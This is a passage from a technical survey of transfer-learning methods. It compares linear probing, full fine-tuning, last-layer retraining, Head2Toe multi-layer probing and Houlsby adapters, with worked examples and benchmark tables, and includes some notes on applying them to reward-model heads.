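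Stopping early would not help, because v climbs steadily from 0 to 1.25 and the prediction at (0, 1) is never better than at the end. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the training data cover only some directions, then under mild conditions linear probing reaches zero out-of-distribution error, while full fine-tuning from a random head has positive out-of-distribution error throughout training. They also tested early stopping on the real networks, using the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate. Full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

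The same model explains why full fine-tuning usually performs better in-distribution. Suppose the training data cover both axes and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 3x₂. No single v can fit both axes when b₁ and b₂ are frozen at 1, but full fine-tuning can adjust the two weights separately.

Real networks follow this account only loosely. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved more, as predicted, but only by about 13%, whereas in the linear model the unseen direction doesn't move at all. On the satellite images, the out-of-distribution features moved more than the in-distribution ones.

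### Starting from a trained head

In the example, the features change because the head starts far from a good value, and b₁ grows while v is still adjusting. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing first, then full fine-tuning from the resulting head. If the head starts at 2, the error is already zero, so training changes nothing. The table shows the example with other starting heads, and with a head that learns ten times faster than the backbone.

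| Training method | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction at (0, 1); correct answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 1.8 | 1.85 | 1.08 | 1.85 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 0 and learns ten times faster | 1.75 | 1.14 | 1.75 |

On the image datasets, linear probing followed by full fine-tuning averaged 85.7% accuracy in-distribution and 68.9% out-of-distribution, about 1 and 10 points higher than full fine-tuning alone. On Living-17, it moved the features roughly a twentieth as far as full fine-tuning alone did. Probing needs little compute, so the two stages together take about as much as full fine-tuning.

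A trained head may also protect the features because its weights are large. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, approximate fine-tuning by its first-order effect. In this approximation, the change in the features grows in proportion to the head's weights, but the change in the output grows with their square. A model with larger head weights can therefore fit the data with smaller changes to its features. On one small language dataset, probing increased the norm of RoBERTa's head from 0.95 to 24.8. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger head weights almost always went with smaller feature changes.

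The drawback of probing and fine-tuning is overconfidence. On another dataset, the worst gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 percentage points. Dividing the outputs by a constant fitted on validation data reduced the gap to 14 percentage points.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, argue that when the new task needs a feature the backbone lacks, a probing stage delays distortion but doesn't prevent it. During probing, the head's weights on the old features partly compensate for the missing one. Once the backbone starts to learn the missing feature during fine-tuning, those weights have to move back, and the old features move with them. In a simulation with 20 pretrained features and one new one, probing followed by fine-tuning ended with about as much distortion as plain fine-tuning. Training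 the head much faster than the backbone caused almost no distortion, though it took many more passes over the data. Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on Living-17, where probing first beat a higher learning rate for the head. The better remedy probably depends on how much the backbone has to learn.

### Exceptions and later tests

According to Kumar and colleagues, linear probing needs good pretrained features and a large distribution shift to outperform full fine-tuning. The shift is small in the close replications of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and full fine-tuning did better on both. To test the effect of feature quality, the researchers replaced MoCo-v2 on Living-17 with a MoCo-v1 network that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning then did better both in-distribution (96% against 92%) and out-of-distribution (71% against 66%).

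Bad features can also make full fine-tuning more accurate than linear probing in the two-dimensional example. If pretraining had set b₂ to 3, linear probing would predict 6 at (0, 1) and full fine-tuning would predict 3.75. The correct answer is still 2, so full fine-tuning is closer, because its smaller head happens to offset part of the backbone's error.

Later work has mostly confirmed that full fine-tuning can lose accuracy, but feature distortion doesn't explain every case. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on photographs, which raised its accuracy on photographs from 82.5% to 88.5% but lowered its accuracy on sketches from 56.9% to 50.6%. The features of the shifted images moved further than those of the photographs, the reverse of what the feature-distortion theory predicts. The head also started from weights that CLIP had derived from the category names, so a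 random head can't have caused the loss. Nam and colleagues propose instead that fine-tuning weakens the link between CLIP's image and text networks. They compared fine-tuning only with CLIP without further training, so the experiment doesn't show how a linear probe would have done.

The choice of backbone can matter more than the choice of method. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), a study of networks pretrained on brain recordings, full fine-tuning did worse than a frozen probe in 28 of 109 conditions. Fine-tuning hurt the EEGPT backbone in 19 of its 24 conditions but helped CBraMod in 19 of 25. The researchers attribute the losses to feature distortion but did not test whether probing before fine-tuning would prevent them.

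### Evidence from language models

Tomihari and Sato tested the two-stage method on 13 text classification datasets, and it beat plain full fine-tuning both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. They used RoBERTa-base, which is small and old by current standards. The result is stronger evidence for improving the head before full fine-tuning than for keeping the backbone frozen permanently.

With newer models, full fine-tuning isn't always the most accurate method, even in-distribution. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares methods across 18 models and 17 text tasks. Accuracy averaged 62.0% before training, 71.8% after full fine-tuning and 74.5% with either LoRA or another small adapter. These results favour small updates to the backbone, but they don't show that training a head alone would be enough.

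Linear probes can also indicate what full fine-tuning will achieve. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took facts that language models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label (for example, "crab" for "Europe"). They fine-tuned all the weights on some places and tested whether the model gave the right label to others. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also choose it for Munich.

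Before this training, the researchers measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer from the frozen hidden states. Across 70 kinds of fact, the probe's accuracy correlated with later generalisation at 0.87 to 0.92 within each of 11 models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the facts, how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the amount of training data. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so the differences were only in generalisation.

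Unfreezing the backbone therefore seems to help little when a linear probe can't extract the needed information, at least with small training sets. A developer who gets a poor probe score has a reason to consider a different backbone or more data before trying full fine-tuning. None of these experiments used preference pairs, and a direct test for reward models has to train the same model with the backbone frozen and with it unfrozen.

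### Retraining only the last layer

A head can also cause poor out-of-distribution accuracy. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, so a network can mostly succeed by recognising the background. They trained the whole network in the usual way, then froze the backbone and replaced the head with one fitted by logistic regression on a small set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common.

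The researchers measured each classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land. The method also worked on two text datasets, with a BERT language model as the backbone.

| Dataset | Misleading cue | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | −3.9 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | −4.0 |
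| MultiNLI (contradiction between sentences) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | −0.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | −4.9 |

So the backbone had learned to recognise birds, but the original head gave too much weight to the background. Even a network trained with no mismatched images, which got only 38.4% on its worst group, reached 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

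A similar repair might work for a reward model that favours long answers. The developer would refit the head on pairs in which length doesn't predict the preferred response. This can work only if such pairs are available and the hidden states contain information about quality apart from length.

The backbone limits how much retraining the head can change a model's behavior. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of an ImageNet classifier on images with altered textures, to make it judge objects by shape. This raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21% to 34%, while training the entire network on the same images raised it to 81%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied head retraining to medical data and found that the retrained heads could still rely on misleading cues.

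### What freezing preserves of earlier abilities

Freezing can also protect what a model could do before training, but freezing only some of the weights may not be enough. Aguilar (2026) points out in *What Should We Freeze?* that the output of a frozen part of a network still changes if trainable weights change its inputs. In one experiment on a small image network, he froze 70% of the units and cut every connection from trainable units into frozen ones. The network kept 57% accuracy on its old task, compared with 33% after full fine-tuning at a low learning rate. Without the cuts, his method for choosing which units to freeze did no better than choosing at random.

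Transformers make such cuts difficult because every layer reads from and adds to a shared running state. Aguilar taught language models 150 invented facts at a learning rate high enough to damage their other abilities. Retention was measured as the lowest score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gets about 25%. Qwen3-1.7B scored 57.7% before training and learned nearly all the facts under every method below.

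| What Aguilar froze in Qwen3-1.7B | Retention |
|---|---|
| Nothing (full fine-tuning) | 26.3% |
| Attention layers | 35.6% |
| Attention layers and a random 35% of feed-forward weights | 42.6% |
| Attention layers and a selected 35% of feed-forward weights | 50.2% |

The selection method in the last row freezes the weights whose changes would most disturb the output. It estimates each weight's effect from the typical size of the input it multiplies and how strongly later computations amplify the result. A standard gradient-based score worked about equally well.

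Adding new weights can disturb a model's old abilities too. Aguilar trained DINOv3, an image model, to recognise three-dimensional shapes. Full fine-tuning cut its accuracy on ordinary images from 72.8% to 2.5%, and an adapter cut it to 37.3%. Adding new units beside a fully frozen backbone left it at 72.5%. A reward head on top of a frozen backbone is safer still, because no trained weight feeds into the backbone. This matters most when several heads, or a head and a chatbot, share one backbone.

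*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models that learn several tasks in turn. Forgetting fell most when training changed only the classifier or shallow adapters. Full fine-tuning changed the hidden states most in the deepest layer, which usually supplies the reward head's input.

Researchers disagree about whether a model must learn less to get this protection. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), freezing parts of a language model reduced forgetting only to the extent that it stopped the model from learning new facts, regardless of which part was frozen. Aguilar's results suggest otherwise, since retention ranged from 26% to 50% while the models learned almost the same number of facts. The two studies measure forgetting differently, and Aguilar's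 learning rate was unusually high, so the trade-off at ordinary settings remains unclear.

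## Head2Toe: one linear head on features from every layer

A linear head on the last layer can fail even when the backbone has computed what the task needs. For instance, an early layer may encode the angle of an object, and later layers may drop it because the pretraining task never required it. *Head2Toe* (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022) kept the backbone frozen but let the head read features from every layer.

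The Head2Toe tests use VTAB-1k, a set of 19 image classification tasks with 1,000 training examples each. Seven tasks use ordinary photographs, four use specialised images such as satellite pictures and medical scans, and eight require counting objects or judging angles and distances in structured scenes. Last-layer features do poorly on this benchmark. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019), which introduced the tasks, reports 65.6% average accuracy for fine-tuning a pretrained network and 57.3% for a linear head on the same network.

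Surprisingly, fine-tuning wins even though it adjusts millions of weights with only 1,000 examples. Evci and colleagues conjecture that it mostly exposes features already present in lower layers and learns few new ones. As evidence, they report that fine-tuning ResNet-50, a convolutional network, averaged 63.6%, while training it from scratch averaged 42.1%. They argue that if 1,000 examples were enough to learn new features, the network trained from scratch would have done about as well. This argument is not conclusive, because pretrained weights may also be a better starting point for learning new features.

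### From a small weight change to a sum of features

The mathematical case for Head2Toe is a first-order Taylor approximation. Let h_i be the activation of unit i, and let w_ij be the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer. Unit j receives the input z_j = Σ_i w_ij h_i. If fine-tuning changes each weight by a small amount Δw_ij, the network's output F changes by approximately

Σ_ij (∂F/∂w_ij) Δw_ij

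The weight w_ij affects the output only through z_j, and raising it by a small amount raises z_j by h_i times that amount. So ∂F/∂w_ij = h_i · ∂F/∂z_j. Substituting this and collecting the terms for each unit i gives

new output ≈ old output + Σ_i c_i(x) h_i, where c_i(x) = Σ_j (∂F/∂z_j) Δw_ij

The change in the output is therefore a weighted sum of activations from throughout the network. A linear head on every layer also computes such a sum, but it uses the same weights for every input, whereas the weights c_i(x) here depend on the input x.

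Suppose a network outputs max(0, h₁ − h₂), and fine-tuning raises the weight on h₁ from 1 to 1.1. When h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.2, a change of 0.1 · h₁. When h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, the output stays at 0, so the coefficient on h₁ would have to be 0. No single coefficient on h₁ gives both changes, although a head with thousands of other features can often compensate.

Evci and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation supports a linear head only if the weights on the most relevant features are roughly the same across inputs. It also requires fine-tuning to change the weights very little, which earlier studies had found it does. The derivation makes the method plausible, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

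### What one extra layer adds

In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a linear head on the 2,048 last-layer features of ResNet-50 plus about 2,048 features from one other layer. For each task, they used the extra layer that gave the highest test accuracy, an "oracle" choice. Accuracy improved by an average of 3.5% over the last layer alone, and the best extra layer varied from task to task.

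The larger head has twice as many weights, which might explain the gain by itself. As a control, Head2Toe took the extra 2,048 features from the last layer of a second ResNet-50, pretrained from a different random start. This did about 1% worse than the oracle. Some of that difference may arise because the oracle picks its layer by test score, but an extra layer of the same network still seems about as useful as a second network and doesn't need a second forward pass.

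The gain was larger on tasks unlike ImageNet, the photographs used for pretraining. Evci and colleagues measure similarity by "domain affinity", which is the accuracy of a linear probe minus that of the network trained from scratch. Its rank correlation with the oracle's gain was −0.75. Part of this correlation is built in, because low linear-probe accuracy tends to lower the affinity and also leaves more room for improvement.

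### The algorithm

Head2Toe doesn't use an oracle. It starts with features from all layers and selects among them using only the training data:

1. Run each training image through the frozen backbone once and record activations throughout the network (at 52 places in ResNet-50).
2. Average neighbouring positions within each layer until the layer has roughly a chosen number of features.
3. Scale each layer's features so that together they form a vector of length 1. This worked better than scaling every feature separately or not scaling at all.
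4. Join the layers into one long vector.
5. Train a linear head on that vector with a group-lasso penalty.
6. Rank the features by the size of their weights and keep the top fraction. Cross-validation on the training set chooses the fraction.
7. Discard the first head and train a new one on the remaining features, without a penalty.

The long vector can have 1.7 million entries, and the final head often uses only a few thousand. With so many more features than examples, training accuracy can't show which features to keep.

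Group lasso encourages the head to ignore whole features. A classifier has one weight per class for each feature, and the penalty adds up the lengths of these weight vectors:

penalty = λ · Σ_i √(Σ_j w_ij²)

Here i runs over features and j over classes. The table shows three features in a two-class problem. One standard way to apply the penalty is to shorten every feature's weight vector by the same amount at each step (1 in this example) and set any vector shorter than that to zero.

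| Feature | Weights for the two classes | Length | Weights after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4 | 5 | 2.4, 3.2 |
| B | 0, 2 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| C | 0.3, −0.4 | 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Feature C drops out. A penalty on the squared weights would shrink all three features by the same proportion, so none would reach zero. Evci and colleagues train the head by stochastic gradient descent and use the lengths only to rank the features. Keeping two-thirds of the features here would leave A and B. They report that the exact value of λ matters little for the ranking.

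A reward head has a single output, so each feature has one weight and group lasso becomes ordinary lasso, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. The first training stage is still convex with the Bradley-Terry loss. Scaling each layer's features to unit length (step 3) would need more care in a language model, because one extreme activation could dominate a layer's norm and shrink every other feature in that layer to nearly zero.

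### Results on VTAB-1k

Evci and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy for each group of tasks.

| Backbone and method | Photographs | Specialised | Structured | All 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, linear probing | 65.2% | 80.6% | 38.1% | 57.0% |
| ResNet-50, Head2Toe | 70.5% | 81.6% | 53.7% | 65.8% |
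| ResNet-50, full fine-tuning | 63.0% | 80.3% | 55.9% | 63.6% |
| ViT-B/16, linear probing | 59.7% | 78.0% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| ViT-B/16, Head2Toe | 71.3% | 82.6% | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning | 65.2% | 81.7% | 52.2% | 63.2% |

Most of the gain over linear probing comes from the extra features rather than from selecting among them. A head trained on all the features with an ordinary lasso penalty reached 64.6% with ResNet-50, and selection added only 1.2 points. Selecting individual features did better than keeping or dropping whole layers. The useful features also differed between tasks. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 20% of their selected features, and reusing another task's selection usually reduced accuracy.

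On average, training Head2Toe took 0.6% of the computation of full fine-tuning, because it reuses stored features. Each adapted model took about 1% of the storage space of a fully fine-tuned one, but still almost six times as much as an ordinary linear head.

Head2Toe's parity with fine-tuning depends on a rather weak baseline. Fine-tuning takes much more compute, so the researchers tried only 4 settings for it, compared with 24 for Head2Toe. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs, fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 33.2%, well below the 48.5% of a plain linear probe. Head2Toe falls behind fine-tuning when the backbone is larger or better pretrained. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Head2Toe beat linear probing by 7 points on VTAB-1k but fell 6 points short of fine-tuning.

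The ResNet-50 results only weakly support another of Evci and colleagues' conclusions, that Head2Toe beats fine-tuning on tasks far from the pretraining data. Fine-tuning did better on all three tasks with the lowest domain affinity, and Head2Toe's largest leads were on photographs, where fine-tuning did badly.

### Where Head2Toe fails

The worst result was on dSpr-Loc, the task of locating a simple shape in an image. With ResNet-50, Head2Toe reached 64.9% and fine-tuning reached 94.8%. Even training from scratch reached 87.9%, so 1,000 examples were enough to learn this task without pretrained features.

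Either the frozen network lacks the information about position or Head2Toe loses it by averaging neighbouring positions. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues, 2025) favours the second explanation. Its method, ComBo, also reads every layer of a frozen backbone, but it keeps all positions separate and feeds them to a small transformer with 1.7 million weights. On a ViT-B/16 pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, Head2Toe scored 47.1% on dSpr-Loc and ComBo scored 89.0%, so the information was in the frozen features. Head2Toe's linear head is probably a problem too, because ComBo's accuracy on structured tasks fell from 56.5% to 45.4% when a linear head replaced its transformer.

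Unfreezing the backbone after selecting the features gave mixed results. With ResNet-50, it raised dSpr-Loc accuracy to 94.2% but lowered the average over all tasks from 65.8% to 59.5%. On EuroSAT, a satellite dataset with ten classes, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 11.0%, close to chance. Using validation data to decide whether to unfreeze for each task raised the average to 68.0%, but this requires as many resources as fine-tuning.

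### Later ways to read many layers

Ramtoula and colleagues compare several methods on the same ViT-B/16. Structured Model Probing is a successor to Head2Toe that adds a small nonlinear network and uses a different penalty. Adapter+ is a recent version of the adapter.

| Method | Backbone | Structured tasks | All 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Frozen | 29.6% | 61.0% |
| Head2Toe | Frozen | 47.7% | 70.9% |
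| Structured Model Probing | Frozen | 55.4% | 73.6% |
| ComBo | Frozen | 59.5% | 74.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Trained | 57.8% | 74.2% |
| LoRA | Frozen, with trained additions inside | 60.1% | 75.6% |
| Adapter+ | Frozen, with trained additions inside | 63.3% | 77.6% |

Reading features from more layers closes most, but not all, of the gap between linear probing and methods that change the backbone's features. Training the best of these probes is also no longer a convex problem, as it is for a linear head. But ComBo needs only 0.9 GB of memory in training, compared with 3.0 GB for Adapter+ and 4.7 GB for full fine-tuning, which both send gradients through the backbone.

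Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, address the weak step in the Taylor argument more directly. They take the summary token and the average of the image tokens from each layer of a vision transformer, and combine these vectors with a small attention module. Unlike a linear head, the module can give a layer more weight for one image than for another. Across 20 datasets, it scored an average of 5.54 points higher than a linear probe on the last layer. Results were unstable when they instead joined the vectors from many layers and fitted a linear classifier.

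The average of the image tokens seems to be important. When Evci and colleagues restricted Head2Toe to the summary token at each layer of ViT-B/16, its average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.3%.

### Intermediate layers under distribution shift

Studies that read a single layer at a time also provide evidence that the last layer isn't always the best one. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, extended the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues to earlier layers. They fitted linear heads on examples from the shifted data and compared the best earlier layer with the last one. For ResNets, the earlier layer scored 16.8 points higher on coloured digits and 6.3 points higher on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. For vision transformers, the differences ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points, so the benefit may depend on the architecture.

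Studies of vision transformers disagree about which layers have the best features. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that a model trained to match images with text has its best general-purpose features in intermediate layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy kept rising up to the last layer in four of five vision transformers. The exception was a model trained to predict the next patch of an image. However, these tests used ImageNet, which is close to what such models see in pretraining, and Head2Toe also gained little on tasks close to the pretraining data.

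### Intermediate layers of language models

Skean and colleagues found a clearer pattern in language models. They tested the features from every layer on 32 text tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average improvements of 2% to 16% depending on the model. The best layer was often about halfway up. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the pretraining objective, which for most of these models is predicting the next word.

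The gain looks smaller for trained linear heads on recent models. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, fitted heads on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models for 24 classification tasks. With the output of the layer 60% of the way up instead of the last layer's, the models scored about half a point higher on average, though Llama 3 1B did 1.1 points worse.

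Changing where in the layer the head reads helped more. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, with a normalisation step before each. Reading from the second normalisation step at 60% depth improved all nine models, by 2.44 points on average, possibly because normalisation brings every token to a similar scale, so a few tokens with huge activations can't dominate the average. The researchers picked this location after seeing the test results, so the gain on new tasks may be somewhat smaller.

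Fine-tuning seems to remove the advantage of intermediate layers. After Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model on a new task, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers instead of peaking in the middle. Ramtoula and colleagues found a similar result with ComBo. Using all layers instead of only the last raised accuracy from 63.6% to 76.5% on an untuned backbone, but lowered it from 76.9% to 76.5% on one already tuned with Adapter+.

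If this carries over to preference data, intermediate layers should help more when the frozen backbone is a general model than when it has already been trained to score responses. This is not a firm rule. Wang and colleagues' ProbeRM, for example, uses six layers of a preference-tuned backbone.

The choice of layers also affects disk space and computation. Storing one vector from each layer of a 16-layer model takes 16 times as much space as storing only the last layer's vector, so the 1.6 GB of embeddings in Sun and colleagues' workflow would grow to about 26 GB. Storing a single layer's vector from 60% depth takes no more space than storing the last layer's, and it saves computation because the backbone can skip the remaining 40% of its layers.

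## Houlsby adapters: small trainable modules inside a frozen network

Head2Toe gives the head more features to choose from, but the frozen backbone already computes all of them. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, also froze the backbone's weights, but they trained small modules called adapters between its layers, which change the features it computes. They describe this as writing to the inner layers instead of only reading from them. They intended adapters for a cloud service that learns one customer's task after another without storing a new copy of the network for each.

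### Inside an adapter

An adapter takes a hidden state z with d entries and changes it in four steps:

1. Multiply z by a matrix W_down, which gives m numbers, with m much smaller than d.
2. Apply a nonlinear function σ to each number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. Multiply by a second matrix, W_up, to get back to d numbers.
4. Add the result to z.

With a bias after each multiplication, this is

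adapter(z) = z + W_up σ(W_down z + b_down) + b_up

In each layer of BERT, the language model that Houlsby and colleagues used, the attention part moves information between tokens and the feed-forward part processes each token separately. Each part computes some function F(x) of its input x, adds the result back to x, and normalises the sum. They put one adapter after each part, just before the addition:

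new state = normalise(x + adapter(F(x)))

Training adjusts the adapters, the scales and shifts in the normalisation steps, and the head.

The two matrices contain 2md weights and the biases add m + d parameters. With d = 768 and m = 64, one adapter has 98,304 + 832 = 99,136 parameters. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and therefore 24 adapters, which together have about 2.4 million parameters, roughly 2% of the network's 110 million. The narrow middle keeps this number low, since a single 768 × 768 matrix would have almost six times as many parameters as a whole adapter.

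An adapter's exact position matters only a little. In *Adapters Strike Back*, Steitz and Roth (2024) tried four positions around the feed-forward part of a vision transformer. Average accuracy on the 19 VTAB tasks ranged from 75.1% for the position Houlsby and colleagues chose to 76.0% for an adapter at the very end of the layer.

### Why adapters start near the identity

If the weights in W_down and W_up start close to zero, the adapter initially returns z almost unchanged, so training starts from a network that behaves like the pretrained one. Large random weights would give the frozen layers inputs unlike any they received in pretraining.

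Houlsby and colleagues drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, cut off at two standard deviations. If d = 768, m = 64, σ is ReLU and the entries of z have a typical size of 1, the adapter initially changes each entry by about 0.012. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the change would be about 1.2, larger than the entry itself, because the adapter multiplies by two weight matrices and the change grows with the square of the standard deviation. In tests with standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 1, accuracy was stable below 0.01 and got worse when the initial weights were too large.

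Some later designs start W_up at exactly zero and W_down at random values. One is *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026), a method for adding inputs such as audio to a frozen embedding model. If both matrices and their biases started at zero, neither matrix would ever change. The gradient for W_up would be zero because the adapter's middle values would be zero, and the gradient for W_down would be zero because W_up is zero. Starting W_up at exactly zero doesn't seem to improve accuracy. Steitz and Roth got 75.5% that way and 76.0% with the original small random weights.

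### What an adapter can do that a head cannot

The linear reward head discussed earlier could not match a response's length to the prompt's request, because the request cancels in the difference vector. Let l be 1 for a long response and −1 for a short one, and let q be 1 when the prompt asks for detail and −1 when it asks for brevity.

An adapter with m = 2 solves this. Its two middle values are ReLU(l + q) and ReLU(−l − q), and W_up adds both to a third coordinate of the hidden state. That coordinate rises by 2 when the length matches the request and otherwise stays the same, so a linear head on the new features can rank every pair.

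A two-layer head could do the same if l and q both reach the hidden state it takes as input. Unlike a head of any size, an adapter lower in the network can also change what information reaches that state, because it alters the states that later attention layers work on and therefore what they move to the last token.

An adapter can do more than a linear head only because of its nonlinearity σ and the layers after it. Without σ, an adapter placed directly before a linear head would add nothing, because w·(z + W_up W_down z) is still linear in z. The nonlinearity and the later layers also make training non-convex, whereas training a linear head alone is convex.

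### The original experiments

Houlsby and colleagues tested adapters on the standard GLUE language tasks, 17 other text classification datasets, and SQuAD, where the model must search a paragraph for the answer to a question.

| Test | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Weights trained per task with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, best m for each task | 80.4 | 80.0 | 3.6% |
| GLUE, m = 64 for every task | 80.4 | 79.6 | 2.1% |
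| 17 other datasets | 73.7 | 73.3 | 1.14% |
| SQuAD, m = 64 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 2% |

The GLUE score averages several measures, the next row shows accuracy, and the SQuAD score measures overlap with the correct answer. Storing models for all 17 other datasets takes 17 times as much space as BERT if each model is fully fine-tuned, and 1.19 times as much with adapters.

Adapters did better than full fine-tuning on 8 of the 17 datasets. More than half of full fine-tuning's 0.4-point average lead comes from one dataset for detecting spam text messages, where adapters scored 95.1% and full fine-tuning 99.3%. The adapter result there varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

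The location of the trained weights can matter more than their number. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning reached 84.4% and adapters with about 2 million weights reached 83.7%. Training only the top transformer layer and the head reached 77.8%, though it trained about 9 million weights. A linear head alone would probably have done worse. But on the 17 other datasets, choosing the best number of top layers for each one gave 74.0%, slightly better than adapters or full fine-tuning, while training about half of the network on average.

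Training only the normalisation steps, with about 40,000 weights, lost about 4 points on MNLI.

### Module size and the role of each layer

Adapter size made little difference. On GLUE, average validation accuracy was 86.2% with m = 8, 85.8% with m = 64 and 85.7% with m = 256. On SQuAD, even adapters with m = 2 scored 89.9. Houlsby and colleagues also tried extra layers inside the adapter, other nonlinearities, and adapters placed parallel to the main layers, and found no significant gain.

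Houlsby et al. then removed adapters from a trained network without retraining it. Removing them from any single layer reduced accuracy by at most 2%. Removing all of them reduced accuracy to 37% on MNLI and 69% on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, which is what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. The adapters in the lower layers mattered least, and on MNLI, removing them from the first five layers had almost no effect.

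In *AdapterDrop*, Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) left out the lower adapters from the start of training, which is a fairer test because the upper ones can compensate. Without adapters in the first five of 12 layers, the model kept 97.1% of its GLUE performance. Performance fell most on CoLA, so some tasks seem to need changes in the lower layers.

### What adapters cost

Like LoRA, adapters need a backward pass through the frozen layers but no gradients for the frozen weights. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) therefore counts four operations per token for each frozen weight and six for each added weight in LoRA, and the same count applies to adapters.

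| Training method for 110-million-weight BERT | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Head only | about 220 million |
| Adapters with m = 64 | about 454 million |
| Full fine-tuning | about 660 million |

By this count, full fine-tuning takes 1.45 times as much computation as adapters. This is consistent with measurements by Rücklé and colleagues, who found that training steps with Houlsby adapters ran at 1.33 to 1.53 times the speed of full fine-tuning. Head-only training needs less than half the computation of adapters, even without stored hidden states.

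A developer can still store hidden states if the adapters are only in the upper layers, because the states entering the first adapted layer stay fixed. But attention needs the states for every token, so a 300-token response with hidden states of 2,048 numbers takes up 1.2 MB, instead of 4 KB for a single token's state. The 400,000 responses in Sun and colleagues' training set would take up about 490 GB instead of 1.6 GB.

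Adapters also slow the finished model, because each one is an extra step that must wait for the previous step. *LoRA* reports that Houlsby adapters added 3.0% to the running time of GPT-2 medium on batches of 32 texts of 512 tokens each, but 30.3% on a single text of 128 tokens. The extra arithmetic is tiny in both cases, but with a small batch the GPU has too little parallel work to hide the delay. A reward model that scores large batches of long responses should be closer to the lower figure. LoRA avoids the delay by merging its added weights into the frozen ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as the standard method for language models and adapters as "rarely used".

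Because adapters are separate modules, a developer can recover the exact pretrained network by bypassing them and restoring the old normalisation weights. Several tasks can therefore share the network without forgetting. This protection doesn't apply while an adapter is active, which is how the adapter in Aguilar's DINOv3 experiment could damage accuracy on ordinary images.

### AdapterTune: head-only training, adapters and full fine-tuning

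*AdapterTune* (Khazem, 2026) compares the three options on five image datasets. The backbones are three vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, with 5, 22 and 86 million weights. Each has one adapter at the end of every layer, with m = 16 and W_up starting at zero. By the formula above, that adds 76,000 to 304,000 weights. The table averages accuracy over the three backbones.

| Dataset | Head only | Adapters | Full fine-tuning |
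|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 90.7% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 73.8% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54.8% | 96.3% | 97.4% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 91.5% | 93.1% | 88.4% |
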